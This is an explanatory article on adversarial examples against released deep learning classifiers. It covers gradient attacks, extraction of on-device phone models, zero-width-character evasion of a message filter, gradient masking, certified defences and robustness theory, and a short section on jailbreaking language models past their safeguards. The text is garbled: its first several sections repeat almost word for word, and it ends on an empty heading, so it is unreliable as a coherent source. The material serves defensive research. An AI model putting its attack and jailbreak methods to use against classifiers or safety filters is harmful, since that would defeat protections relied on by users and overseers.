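# Protecting released deep learning systems against new adversarial examples

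## What makes an adversarial example new?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as photographs into "stop sign" or "speed limit", or text messages into "promotional" or "transactional". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that developers set by training on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that such a model misclassifies it. The alteration may be too slight for a person to notice, or an object in plain view. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) cites small stickers on a road surface that misled the lane detector of Tesla's Autopilot and could direct the car into the opposite lane.

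Developers can prepare a model for the adversarial examples that exist while they are building it. After release, people also attack it with examples that did not exist then, and these attackers often have access to the finished product. Resisting the earlier examples is weak evidence that the model will resist the later ones. The strength of that evidence depends on what "new" means, because a new example could be anything from an old trick sent again to an attack by someone who has spent months studying the defence.

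### How attackers make adversarial examples

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual definition for images. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within some small distance ε of a natural input x, under a chosen measure of distance, and the model misclassifies it. The limit is meant to keep the true label the same, since a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel is changed very slightly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose.

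The word "attack" can mean two things, and much of what follows depends on the distinction. The first is the attack type, which is the set of changes the attacker may make. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, write it as a function T that gives, for each input x, the set T(x) of permitted variants. One common type lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Another limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. Other types allow small spatial distortions, colour shifts, simulated weather, or patches, where the attacker may change a small region of the image in any way.

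The attack procedure is the algorithm that searches the permitted set for a variant that fools the model. Nobody can compute the worst variant exactly for a deep network, so attackers approximate it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard method, projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point in the permitted set. At each step, it calculates how the model's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and brings the result back into the set if it falls outside. After many steps, perhaps a thousand, it returns the resulting image. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Because an attack can miss variants that fool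 the model, accuracy against the worst variants may be lower than the reported figure but cannot be higher.

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradients in this procedure. Researchers call this a white-box attack. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers and has to estimate the gradients from a large number of queries or find a way to do without them. One way is to build a substitute model, make examples against it, and use them on the target. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made against one model also fools another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. Transfer doesn't always work, though. When Song and colleagues made examples against one model and tested them on newly trained ones, between 7% and 17% still misled the new model.

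Security engineers assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. The weights of a model on millions of phones make a poor secret because everyone who buys the phone has a copy, and replacing the weights takes a software update.

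The best-known defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer runs an attack procedure against the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the resulting examples correctly. But the developer has to choose an attack type and procedure to train with, and Song and colleagues point out that the model can still misclassify examples produced by other attacks.

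### Why release favours the attacker

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights and release it. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) explains that training updates are unreliable and can ruin a working model, so it is safer to test one version thoroughly and keep it fixed. This is sensible for ordinary inputs, but Goodfellow argues that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" against an attacker.

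His argument is that an attacker can find one mistake and keep resubmitting it. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of ordinary images wrong and an attacker may submit 10,000 images. On average, the attacker finds a mistake after 50 tries, then submits the same image 9,950 more times, which raises the error rate from 2% to about 99.5%. For an ordinary error rate r and m submissions, the error rate under this attack is 1 − 1/(rm), which approaches 1 as m grows, however small r is. To keep it down to 5% over 10,000 submissions, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in ten thousand. The attack doesn't require altering any pixels, and adversarial training doesn't help against it, since that generally leaves the error rate on ordinary images unchanged or makes it slightly worse.

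Having a copy of the system removes the other thing that might deter an attacker, the consequences of failed attempts. Goodfellow imagines an intruder who hopes to fool the face recognition at a guarded entrance by wearing glasses with a specially designed pattern on the frames. Each pair that fails risks an arrest. If the recognition system is on sale, though, the intruder can buy one, test the glasses at home and turn up only with a pair that works. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that attackers on deployed systems with millions of users seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the model, so a frozen copy helps them by letting them make their failed attempts in private.

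Song and colleagues put the same point in terms of time. A manufacturer typically installs one factory-designed model in all its products and leaves it there until the next software upgrade. The attacker can extract that model from the release or from the memory of a purchased unit, study it, and construct examples that work on every unit carrying it. (Their own answer is to have each device train fresh models after release.)

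Many phones fit this description, and phones are the best-documented case among real products. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple devices and system images. One of them filters text messages in Indian English, and the copies from iOS, iPadOS and a test device were byte-for-byte identical. Inserting invisible zero-width characters between the letters changed the filter's classification of 13 of 20 test messages (65%), and the altered outputs were bit-for-bit identical across all three copies. The 65% is only a rough figure because the sample is tiny, but the agreement between copies doesn't depend on sample size, since identical files give identical outputs.

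The same files can also stay in use for a long time. Of six message-filter files the team took from an old iPhone X running iOS 16.7, four were byte-identical to files on the iOS 26.1 test device. The models were not always difficult to read either, since 368 of the 1,137 files held learned weights with no encryption that the team's software could recognise.

Android is similar. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes a survey of more than 200,000 apps that yielded 16,500 models. The review also has a caveat, discussed below.

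## What makes an adversarial example new?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. It might label a photograph "stop sign" or "speed limit", or a text message "promotional" or "transactional". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are functions with very many adjustable values, called weights, that developers set by training on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make such a model get it wrong. The alteration may be too slight for a person to notice, or an object in plain view. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) cites small stickers on a road surface that misled the lane detector of Tesla's Autopilot and could direct the car into the opposite lane.

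Developers can prepare a model for the adversarial examples that exist while they are building it. After release, the model also receives examples created later, often by people with access to the finished product. Success against the earlier examples is weak evidence of success against the later ones. How weak depends on what "new" means, because the word covers anything from a known attack used again to an attack by someone who has studied the defence closely.

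### How attackers make adversarial examples

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition for images. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and it lies within some small distance ε of a natural input x, under a chosen measure of distance. The limit is meant to keep the correct label the same, since a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel is changed very slightly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker.

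The word "attack" covers two things, one of which is the attack type, meaning the set of changes that the attacker may make. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function T that maps each input x to the set T(x) of permitted variants. One common type lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Another limits the overall Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. Other types allow small spatial distortions, colour shifts, simulated weather, or patches, which are small regions of the picture that the attacker may change in any way.

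The attack procedure is the algorithm that searches the permitted set for a variant that fools the model. Finding the worst variant is infeasible in practice for a deep network, so attackers approximate it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard method, projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point inside the permitted set. It then computes how the model's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) responds to each pixel, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the result back into the set if it has left. After many steps, perhaps a thousand, it returns the resulting image. Researchers usually report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Because the search is imperfect, accuracy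 against the worst permitted changes can only be the same as the reported figure or lower.

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradients in this procedure, which makes it a white-box attack. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers and has to estimate the gradients from many queries or find a way to do without them. One way is to use transfer. An example made against one model will often fool another, even one with a different architecture and different training data, so the attacker can build a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting examples against the target. Transfer doesn't always work. When Song and colleagues tested examples made against one model on newly trained models, the examples misled the new models 7% to 17% of the time.

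Security engineers assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The weights of a model on millions of phones make a poor secret because replacing them takes a software update and everyone who buys the phone has a copy.

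The best-known defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer runs an attack procedure against the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the resulting examples correctly. The examples therefore change as the model changes. But the developer has to choose an attack type and procedure for training, and Song and colleagues point out that examples made with a different type or procedure can still defeat the model.

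### Why release favours the attacker

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights and release it. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, explains that they do this because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a working model, so it is safer to test one version thoroughly and leave it unchanged. This is sensible for ordinary inputs, but Goodfellow argues that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" for an attacker.

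Suppose a classifier gets 2% of ordinary images wrong and an attacker may submit 10,000 images. Without altering any of them, the attacker finds a mistake after 50 tries on average, then submits the same image for the remaining 9,950, which raises the error rate from 2% to about 99.5%. For an ordinary error rate r and m submissions, the error rate under this attack is 1 − 1/(rm), which approaches 1 as m grows, however small r is. To keep it down to 5% over 10,000 submissions, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in ten thousand. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it generally leaves the error rate on ordinary images unchanged or makes it slightly worse.

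A private, frozen copy also lets attackers make failed attempts unseen and without risk. Goodfellow imagines an intruder who hopes to fool the face recognition at a guarded entrance by wearing glasses with specially patterned frames. The intruder risks arrest with each pair that fails. If the recognition system is on sale, the intruder can buy one, test the glasses at home and turn up only with a pair that works. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the model.

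Song and colleagues focus on adversarial examples constructed after a model is released. A manufacturer often installs one factory-designed model in all its products and leaves it there until the next software upgrade. An attacker can extract that model from the release or from the memory of a purchased unit, study it, and construct examples that work on every unit carrying it. Song and colleagues therefore propose that each device train fresh models after release.

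Many real products fit this description, and phones are the best-documented case. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from Apple devices and system images. One of them filters text messages in Indian English, and the copies from iOS, iPadOS and a test device were byte-identical. When the team inserted invisible zero-width characters between the letters of a message, the filter's classification changed for 13 of 20 test messages, and the altered outputs were bit-identical on all three copies. The sample is tiny, so the 65% is only a rough figure. The agreement between copies is more reliable, because identical files running the same computation should give identical outputs.

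The same files can also stay in use for a long time. Four of the six message-filter files that the team took from an old iPhone X running iOS 16.7 were byte-identical to files on the iOS 26.1 test device. Reading the models was not always difficult either, because 368 of the 1,137 files held learned weights in plain form, with no encryption that the team's software could recognise.

A survey of more than 200,000 Android apps yielded 16,500 models, according to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026). *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did protect them. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) is an early attempt to use such access to create working adversarial examples against real apps. In *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape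 of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026), Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe a later attack that succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. All 53 had adapted their models from existing pre-trained ones, and the attackers used this connection to build close substitutes. Phone models usually ship in a form that can make predictions but cannot compute gradients. Researchers have reduced this obstacle by writing tools that convert the models back to a form that can.

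Not every exposed model is easy to attack, however. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* notes that the more elaborate extraction methods, which read a model out of memory or infer it from side effects such as power use, work in lab tests but often fail on real apps. Huang and colleagues stress that the attacker still has to get the altered input into somebody else's phone, where the owner normally decides what the camera sees. This objection is much stronger for a skin-cancer app than for a message filter, which is built to read text from strangers. Evtimov and colleagues go further and say that the tiny pixel changes studied in research are not a significant concern for deployed systems, because most attackers cannot make them and have cruder options that work.

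They also found that exploitable weaknesses persisted long after their discovery because fixes come slowly. Other software grows to depend on a model's particular outputs, and a company with stored data from the old version may have to run both versions until enough new data accumulates.

### Four grades of newness

An example that reaches a released model can be new to different degrees:

1. Replay: the attacker sends a stored example that existed before the defence was finished.
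2. Fresh search: the attacker runs a known procedure against the defended model itself, within an attack type that the defender prepared for.
3. Unseen attack type: the attacker makes changes of a kind that played no part in building or tuning the defence.
4. Adaptive attack: the attacker studies this particular defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

A very small classifier can show the difference between replay and fresh search. It takes two numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "positive" if the score is above 0. With weights (1, 1), the point (0.3, 0.2) scores 0.5 and is correctly classified as positive. The attacker may move each coordinate by at most 0.3. Lowering both by the full amount gives (0, −0.1), which scores −0.1, so the model misclassifies it.

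The developer stores that example and retrains, and the weights become (2, −1). The stored example now scores 0.1, which is correct. But the attacker can look at the new weights too. The second weight is now negative, so raising the second coordinate lowers the score. The attacker can therefore try (0, 0.5), which scores −0.5.

| Point | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
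| (0.3, 0.2), the original | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0, −0.1), the stored example | −0.1, wrong | 0.1 |
| (0, 0.5), the new example | 0.5 | −0.5, wrong |

The old model classified (0, 0.5) correctly, so a collection of its failures would not have included that point. The retrained model passes the replay test, but it does worse than the old model against an attacker who starts again, because the lowest score within reach has dropped from −0.1 to −0.5.

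For a linear model, one can compute that lowest score exactly. The attacker moves every coordinate by the full allowance ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here the drop is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the old weights and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for the new ones. This attack is the fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows gives the worst case for a linear model. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) also calls it the strongest possible attack on a linear model under a per-coordinate limit.

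No choice of the two weights would protect this point. The attacker can move it to (0, 0), where the score is 0 whatever the weights are, and 0 does not count as positive. The developer would have to change the form of the model, for instance by adding a constant to every score, which would also move the boundary for all other points.

Passing a replay test shows little more than that the model handles the stored inputs. Goodfellow illustrates this with a deliberately crude "memorization defense", which stores every input it has seen and declines to answer when one is repeated. It stops exact replay completely, which is useful because replay takes little effort, but an attacker could try to get around it by adding a little noise.

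A pass on fresh search is stronger evidence, because it means that this procedure, with these settings, found few errors within this attack type even though it ran against the finished model. But a search of a deep network can miss errors that are there. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing with the same attack that the developer trained on, because the model may have learned to defeat the search through gradient masking, in which the gradients around an image no longer point towards nearby errors. Many defences score almost perfectly against the fast gradient sign method for similar reasons. One check is to run procedures that use no gradients. These should find fewer errors than the white-box attack, and if they find more, masking is the likely explanation. A mathematical proof, where available, removes this doubt, but only for particular inputs and a stated attack type.

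Robustness to an unseen attack type shows that the protection extends beyond what the developer prepared for, at least to the types tested, but not whether it extends to types nobody tried. The examples also have to be made against the defended model, or the test only replays existing examples of an unfamiliar type. Carlini and colleagues insist that fooling a model with some other kind of change does not refute a developer's claim of robustness to changes within a certain Euclidean distance. It does show that the claim may be of limited use to people who rely on the product, since real attackers are not restricted to those changes.

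An adaptive attack is the hardest test for a defence to pass, and a pass is also the hardest to interpret. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen of the defences they took from leading machine learning conferences, although almost all of the original papers had tested adaptive attacks. They used only well-known techniques and reduced most of the defences to the accuracy of a baseline model. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A slight change to the input altered which values were kept, so the output changed abruptly and the gradients became useless. An attacker who understands this can instead use a method that needs only the model's outputs.

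A developer's own adaptive test is therefore rather weak evidence that a defence works, and a serious attempt by outsiders to break it is stronger evidence. Even then, failed attacks show only that nobody has broken the defence yet, and no number of them establishes the real claim, that no attack exists.

The grades are not strictly ordered. Tramèr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence but kept within its stated limits, so they used no unseen type. Someone who knows nothing about a defence may find an unseen type by chance. A model can do well against adaptive attacks and badly against unseen types, or the reverse, so a report of "robustness to new attacks" should specify which kind is meant.

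### Jailbreaks

For language models, the equivalent problem is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give output its safeguards are there to block. The four grades carry over fairly well. People can repost a known prompt, run a known search tool against the current model, try a form of disguise that the developer never trained on, or study one particular filter and write prompts to get past it. The analogy is looser in other respects. An image attack starts from an original picture and stays close to it, whereas a jailbreak may have no original, and there is no agreed limit on how far a prompt may depart from ordinary use, so it is hard to say exactly which prompts a defence covers or when an attack type is unseen. Success is also harder to determine. A classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but someone has to judge whether a language model's reply is harmful, and judges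 can differ. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that because language models serve no single well-defined task, their security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the small-perturbation problems on which progress was already slow.

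## Why is it harder to resist new examples than known ones?

Once a model is released, attackers can choose, for each input, the permitted change that most degrades the model's output. The developer has to settle on the model first, which would favour the attacker even if nobody invented another attack technique.

### The attacker moves second

Suppose a developer has n labelled images and has stored one altered version of each. Write f for the model, xᵢ for an image, x′ᵢ for its stored altered version, yᵢ for its correct label and ℓ for the loss. The average loss on the known examples is

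(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ).

After release, the attacker can look through the whole permitted set T(xᵢ), so the relevant loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) : x′ in T(xᵢ) }.

Carlini and colleagues give essentially this expression, with an average over all natural inputs in place of the n images. Each stored example belongs to its permitted set, so no term in the second sum can be smaller than the matching term in the first. The two losses are equal only if every stored example gives this model as high a loss as any other example in its set. That is unlikely, because the developer chose the model to do well on the list. For the retrained two-weight classifier described above, counting each error as a loss of 1, the first expression gives 0 and the second gives 1.

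The order of moves matters even when both sides have very few options. For example, an attacker may be allowed to make one of two changes to an image, a or b, while the developer chooses between two models, one that misclassifies only a and one that misclassifies only b. If the attacker has to commit first, the developer can pick the model that handles that change and make no errors, but if the developer has to commit first, the attacker can always pick the change that the model misclassifies.

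Repairing the model doesn't solve this problem because, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out, an adaptive attacker will take the changes into account. The paper also recommends measuring accuracy against the best attack for each image, rather than averaging over attacks. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, its average accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who tries both fools it on every image.

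Random testing is a poor way to find a system's worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which has just under a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in a million random tests. An attacker who can search for the failure doesn't have to rely on chance. Tests with attacks that ignore the defence have a similar weakness. Tramèr and colleagues consider them useful only as a sanity check, because it is not hard to stop an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats them as a baseline for language models.

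Still, moving first need not be a large handicap in theory. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) considers a learner that knows the permitted set exactly. If some classifier in the family being learned makes no worst-case errors, roughly (d + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples are enough to get the worst-case error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. Here d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. This result holds for every permitted set, and the number of examples is the same, up to a constant factor, as ordinary classification needs.

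One method draws random subsets of the training data, finds the classifier with the fewest worst-case errors on each, and lets these classifiers vote. With deep networks, nobody can find the best classifier exactly. The learner also has to know the set of possible attacks. Developers usually have an imperfect search and an incomplete idea of what attackers will do, and these two shortcomings cause most of the remaining difficulty.

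### Training against one attack procedure

Adversarial training replaces the maximum with whatever the chosen attack procedure finds. A long search at every training step requires a lot of computation, so early versions often used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full permitted size. For a deep network, this method only guesses at the worst case, because it treats the loss near each image as linear.

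*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) showed that a flexible model trained on single-step adversarial examples can reach a low loss in two ways. It can become robust, or it can bend its loss function so that the attack's straight-line approximation points in the wrong direction and produces weak examples. The paper found that even undefended models easily classified single-step examples made against models of the second kind. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, which is a subtler failure than memorising the attack's output.

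A model with a single input shows how this can happen. Its score is 1 − 5x + 5x², its answer is correct when the score is positive, and the attacker can move x from 0 to anywhere between −1 and 1. At x = 0 the score is 1 and falls as x rises, so the single-step attack jumps to x = 1, where the score is 1 again and the attack fails. An attacker who moves in steps of 0.25 and checks the slope each time reaches x = 0.5 after two steps, where the score is −0.25 and the model is wrong.

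In training runs, the change happens abruptly. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy on single-step examples suddenly rose at around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while accuracy under ten-step projected gradient descent dropped just as suddenly. Single-step accuracy rose on the test images as well as the training images, so a developer who tested on held-back images with the same single-step attack used in training would have seen an improvement. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports the same pattern at about epoch 30 for plain single-step training and about epoch 180 for a faster variant, but not for training with a seven-step attack.

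According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), single-step examples raise the loss about as much as multi-step ones early in training. Later, the loss becomes sharply curved around each image, and the two kinds of example no longer raise it by similar amounts. This is the gradient masking described earlier.

This particular collapse is avoidable, so it doesn't show that fast adversarial training must fail. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) recount that adding a random change before the single step prevented the collapse, but only for small permitted changes. A later method called GradAlign also worked for larger ones but was slow. Their own method, which uses noise differently, matched or beat GradAlign and ran three times as fast. The collapse does show that a model can score well on new examples of the attack type it trained on and still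 fail when someone searches the same set of permitted changes more carefully.

It is less clear to what extent longer searches solve the problem. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that multi-step training still has this problem, although the seven-step run above showed no collapse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) draws a more favourable lesson from the work on images: training on precomputed or weak examples fails quickly, but optimising the examples during training gives meaningful robustness to the attacks that the optimisation covers.

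### From one attack type to another

Even a perfect search gives no information about changes outside the set. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) bounds how much worse a model can do there. In the paper, the source, S, is the attack type that the developer trains against, and the target, T, is the type that the attacker uses. The attacker is unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more. The loss measured on the training data can then understate the real loss, both because the training images are only a sample and because T is larger than S. The bound limits the part of the gap that comes from T being larger.

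It treats the model as two parts, a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a top-level classifier, which turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of the features across an attack type N is

V(h, N) = average over images x of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖, with x₁ and x₂ both in N(x).

In words, for each image, find the two permitted variants whose features lie furthest apart, measure that distance, and average over images. If L_S and L_T are the worst-case losses for the two attack types, the theorem is

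L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T),

where σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output.

The unaltered image belongs to both S and T, so the worst loss within S is at least the loss on that image. Moving from the unaltered image to the worst variant in T shifts the features by at most the distance that the variation measures, and ρ and σ limit how much this shift can raise the loss.

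The difficulty is that V(h, T) depends on the target, which the developer doesn't know. Dai and colleagues therefore assume there is an expansion function s such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor the model could use. This function must increase steadily and approach 0 as its input does. If such a function exists, lowering the variation across the source also lowers the bound for the target, which is the basis for their training penalty.

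Whether a function can link a feature's variation under a known attack, S, to its variation under a new one, T, depends on how the two attacks are related. Suppose S lets the attacker change only the first of two coordinates, while T also allows changes of up to 0.1 in either direction to the second. A feature equal to ten times the second coordinate has a variation of 0 under S and 2 under T, and no function that is 0 at 0 can link these values. The same problem arises if the developer trains only on unaltered images, because no feature varies under S in that case.

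Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for linear feature extractors when the source limits the size of the change under one standard distance and the target also allows changes within a limit under another. The proof also requires a limit on how unevenly the extractor stretches different directions. For deep networks, they have measurements but no proof. They computed both variations on 315 snapshots of image classifiers for each source, and in all four source-target pairs a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above every point. But all four pairs used per-pixel or Euclidean limits, and a line that holds for these snapshots may not hold for every network that training could produce.

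According to the paper, the bound can also be loose and may poorly predict the loss on unforeseen attacks. It limits only the difference between two losses, not the losses themselves. A feature extractor that gives the same output for every image has no variation, so its loss is the same under every attack type, but the model is useless. Without a close relation between source and target, the difference can be very large. One network in the paper kept 67% accuracy under the Euclidean attack it was trained on, but less than 1% once the attacker could also use small spatial distortions.

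### Learning when the attack type is unknown

A developer who knows nothing about the attack type can't make up for it with more ordinary training data. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* that a learner that sees only samples can fail even when the attack is known to be one of a few types. Suppose a blurred image could be an altered stop sign under one attack type and an altered speed-limit sign under another. The training data look the same in both cases, so whichever label the model gives the image is wrong in one of them.

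*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies what changes if the learner can query the attacker. In the most favourable setting, the learner submits a model and a labelled example to a perfect attack oracle, which either confirms that no permitted change to the example fools the model or returns one that does. The paper's simplest algorithm goes through the training examples, updates the model on every counterexample, and stops when a full pass produces none.

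The number of counterexamples this takes depends on the Littlestone dimension of the family of classifiers. This is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when inputs arrive one at a time and the learner sees the correct label after each. If the dimension is finite, the algorithm stops and, with high probability, the resulting model is also robust on future inputs. If it is infinite, Montasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee success for every permitted set.

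Cut-off rules, which label a number positive up to some cut-off and negative beyond it, show how much harder learning is when the permitted set is unknown. Their VC dimension is 1 however many cut-offs there are, so a learner that knows the set needs few examples. If the set is unknown and there are 1,025 possible cut-offs, there are cases in which any learner needs at least 5 queries to the oracle. With about a million cut-offs it needs at least 10, and if the cut-off can be any real number, there is no upper limit on the number of queries needed. Even perfect knowledge of the distribution of unaltered inputs doesn't help, so the queries are needed purely to find out what the attacker can do.

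Unlike a perfect oracle, a real attack procedure can miss changes that fool the model. Montasser and colleagues also analysed a developer who trains against such a procedure, then freezes and releases the model. They could guarantee a low error rate against future attacks by the same procedure, provided that some classifier in the family resists it and that the procedure doesn't change over time. A stronger procedure might do far better against the same model, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much better.

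Defence is easier if the model can keep learning after release. Each time an attack succeeds, the developer must notice it, obtain the correct label and update the model. The total number of successful attacks is then at most the Littlestone dimension, whatever procedure the attacker uses and even if that procedure changes. For the 1,025 cut-offs, the limit is 10. This guarantee also requires that some classifier in the family resist all the permitted changes. It counts all successes equally, although even the first could cause serious harm, such as steering a car into the opposite lane.

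Even partial knowledge of the attacker's possible changes can help a great deal. Lechner and colleagues consider a developer who knows that the changes have a limited size, under a known measure of distance, but doesn't know the limit. If some classifier in the family makes no worst-case errors under the true limit, the developer can learn from samples alone by finding the largest limit at which some classifier still makes no such errors on the training data. This works for any family with finite VC dimension. Without the assumption that such an error-free classifier exists, samples alone are not enough, but learning is possible if the developer also has a perfect attack oracle.

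### What a certificate covers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change in a stated set alters the model's answer on a given input. Within that set, the attacker gains no advantage from moving second, even with a search procedure invented later.

However, the proof covers only the permitted set, and developers usually design the defence for that set from the start. Montasser and colleagues describe how this works for randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. The noise has to suit the type of attack, so developers use Gaussian noise for changes of limited Euclidean length. Other certified methods train the model with a loss function derived from the permitted set, so developers have to change the training if they change the set.

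A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the total change has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. A certificate for changes of length up to 0.5 doesn't cover this, even though each value has barely changed. The attack may still fail, but the proof no longer rules it out.

A developer could in principle certify a larger or more realistic set, but this has been hard in practice. The research group Locus Lab (2020) observed that attacks had come to reflect real-world transformations, while researchers had largely struggled to extend defences beyond mathematically convenient sets, because the methods for building and testing defences need a precisely defined set. Hanneke and Shaeiri add that provable defences have historically been hard to scale to powerful networks and large datasets.

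### Could one broad set cover future attacks?

A developer could avoid much of this by preparing for a set broad enough to contain most future attacks. This is a reasonable hope because attack types overlap. If T lies within S, the worst-case loss for T cannot exceed that for S, even if the developer doesn't know what T is. For example, a model that resisted every change of Euclidean length up to 1.74 would also resist the 8/255 attack just described.

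The most ambitious candidate sets use a perceptual distance, which compares images by the features that a neural network computes from them, to approximate how different they look to people. Dai and colleagues note that one such set contains a large portion of the per-pixel, Euclidean, colour and spatial attacks that researchers used to test it. This overlap helps a model trained on the set resist those attacks. The protection is real, but it is poor evidence that the model would resist attacks outside the set, such as conspicuous stickers on a road.

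For the plan to work, some classifier also has to be right across the whole set. For example, two inputs might lie on a line, one labeled negative at 0 and one labeled positive at 1. A boundary at 0.5 classifies both correctly if the attacker can move each by up to 0.4. If the attacker can move each by up to 0.6, both can reach 0.5, where no classifier can be right about both. Enlarging the set creates more such conflicts. Lechner and colleagues cite several studies in which training for robustness to an unsuitable set reduced ordinary accuracy, so a developer can't simply choose the largest set.

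The ideal set would contain every altered image that people would still label the same way as the original. A classifier that agreed with people would label them all correctly, but nobody can list or search the whole set. Montasser and colleagues similarly note that only approximate attackers exist for the set of images that people cannot tell apart from the original.

Searching for adversarial examples is difficult even within sets that researchers can define. In a result that Dai and colleagues cite, a model trained on perceptual changes up to a distance of 1 was only 9.8% accurate under the strongest perceptual attack at a distance of 0.5, well within the set that the training was supposed to cover. Their variation penalty raised accuracy to 30.8%, but the model was still wrong on more than two thirds of the images.

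A developer who can't find one suitable set might list many candidates and learn which one applies. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) shows that a long list need not lead to many more mistakes. The learner keeps one predictor for each candidate type, follows the majority, drops predictors that make mistakes, and starts again with all of them if none are left. If the best learner given the true type makes at most L mistakes, this one makes at most (L + 1) × log₂ G, where G is the number of candidates. With L = 3, a list of 1,024 types gives at most 40 mistakes, and doubling the list raises that limit by only 4. But the true type has to be on the list, and the learner has to receive the unaltered input and its correct label after every round, which a frozen model can't use.

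If a model is allowed to decline to answer, one classifier no longer has to be right everywhere. Lechner and colleagues count no error when a model abstains on an altered input, though it must still answer correctly on unaltered ones. Under that rule, they prove that learning is possible without querying the attacker for some combinations of attack types that no learner could otherwise handle. A message filter could pass doubtful cases to a person, but a lane detector on a moving car may not have that option.

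## How is a test against unseen attacks set up?

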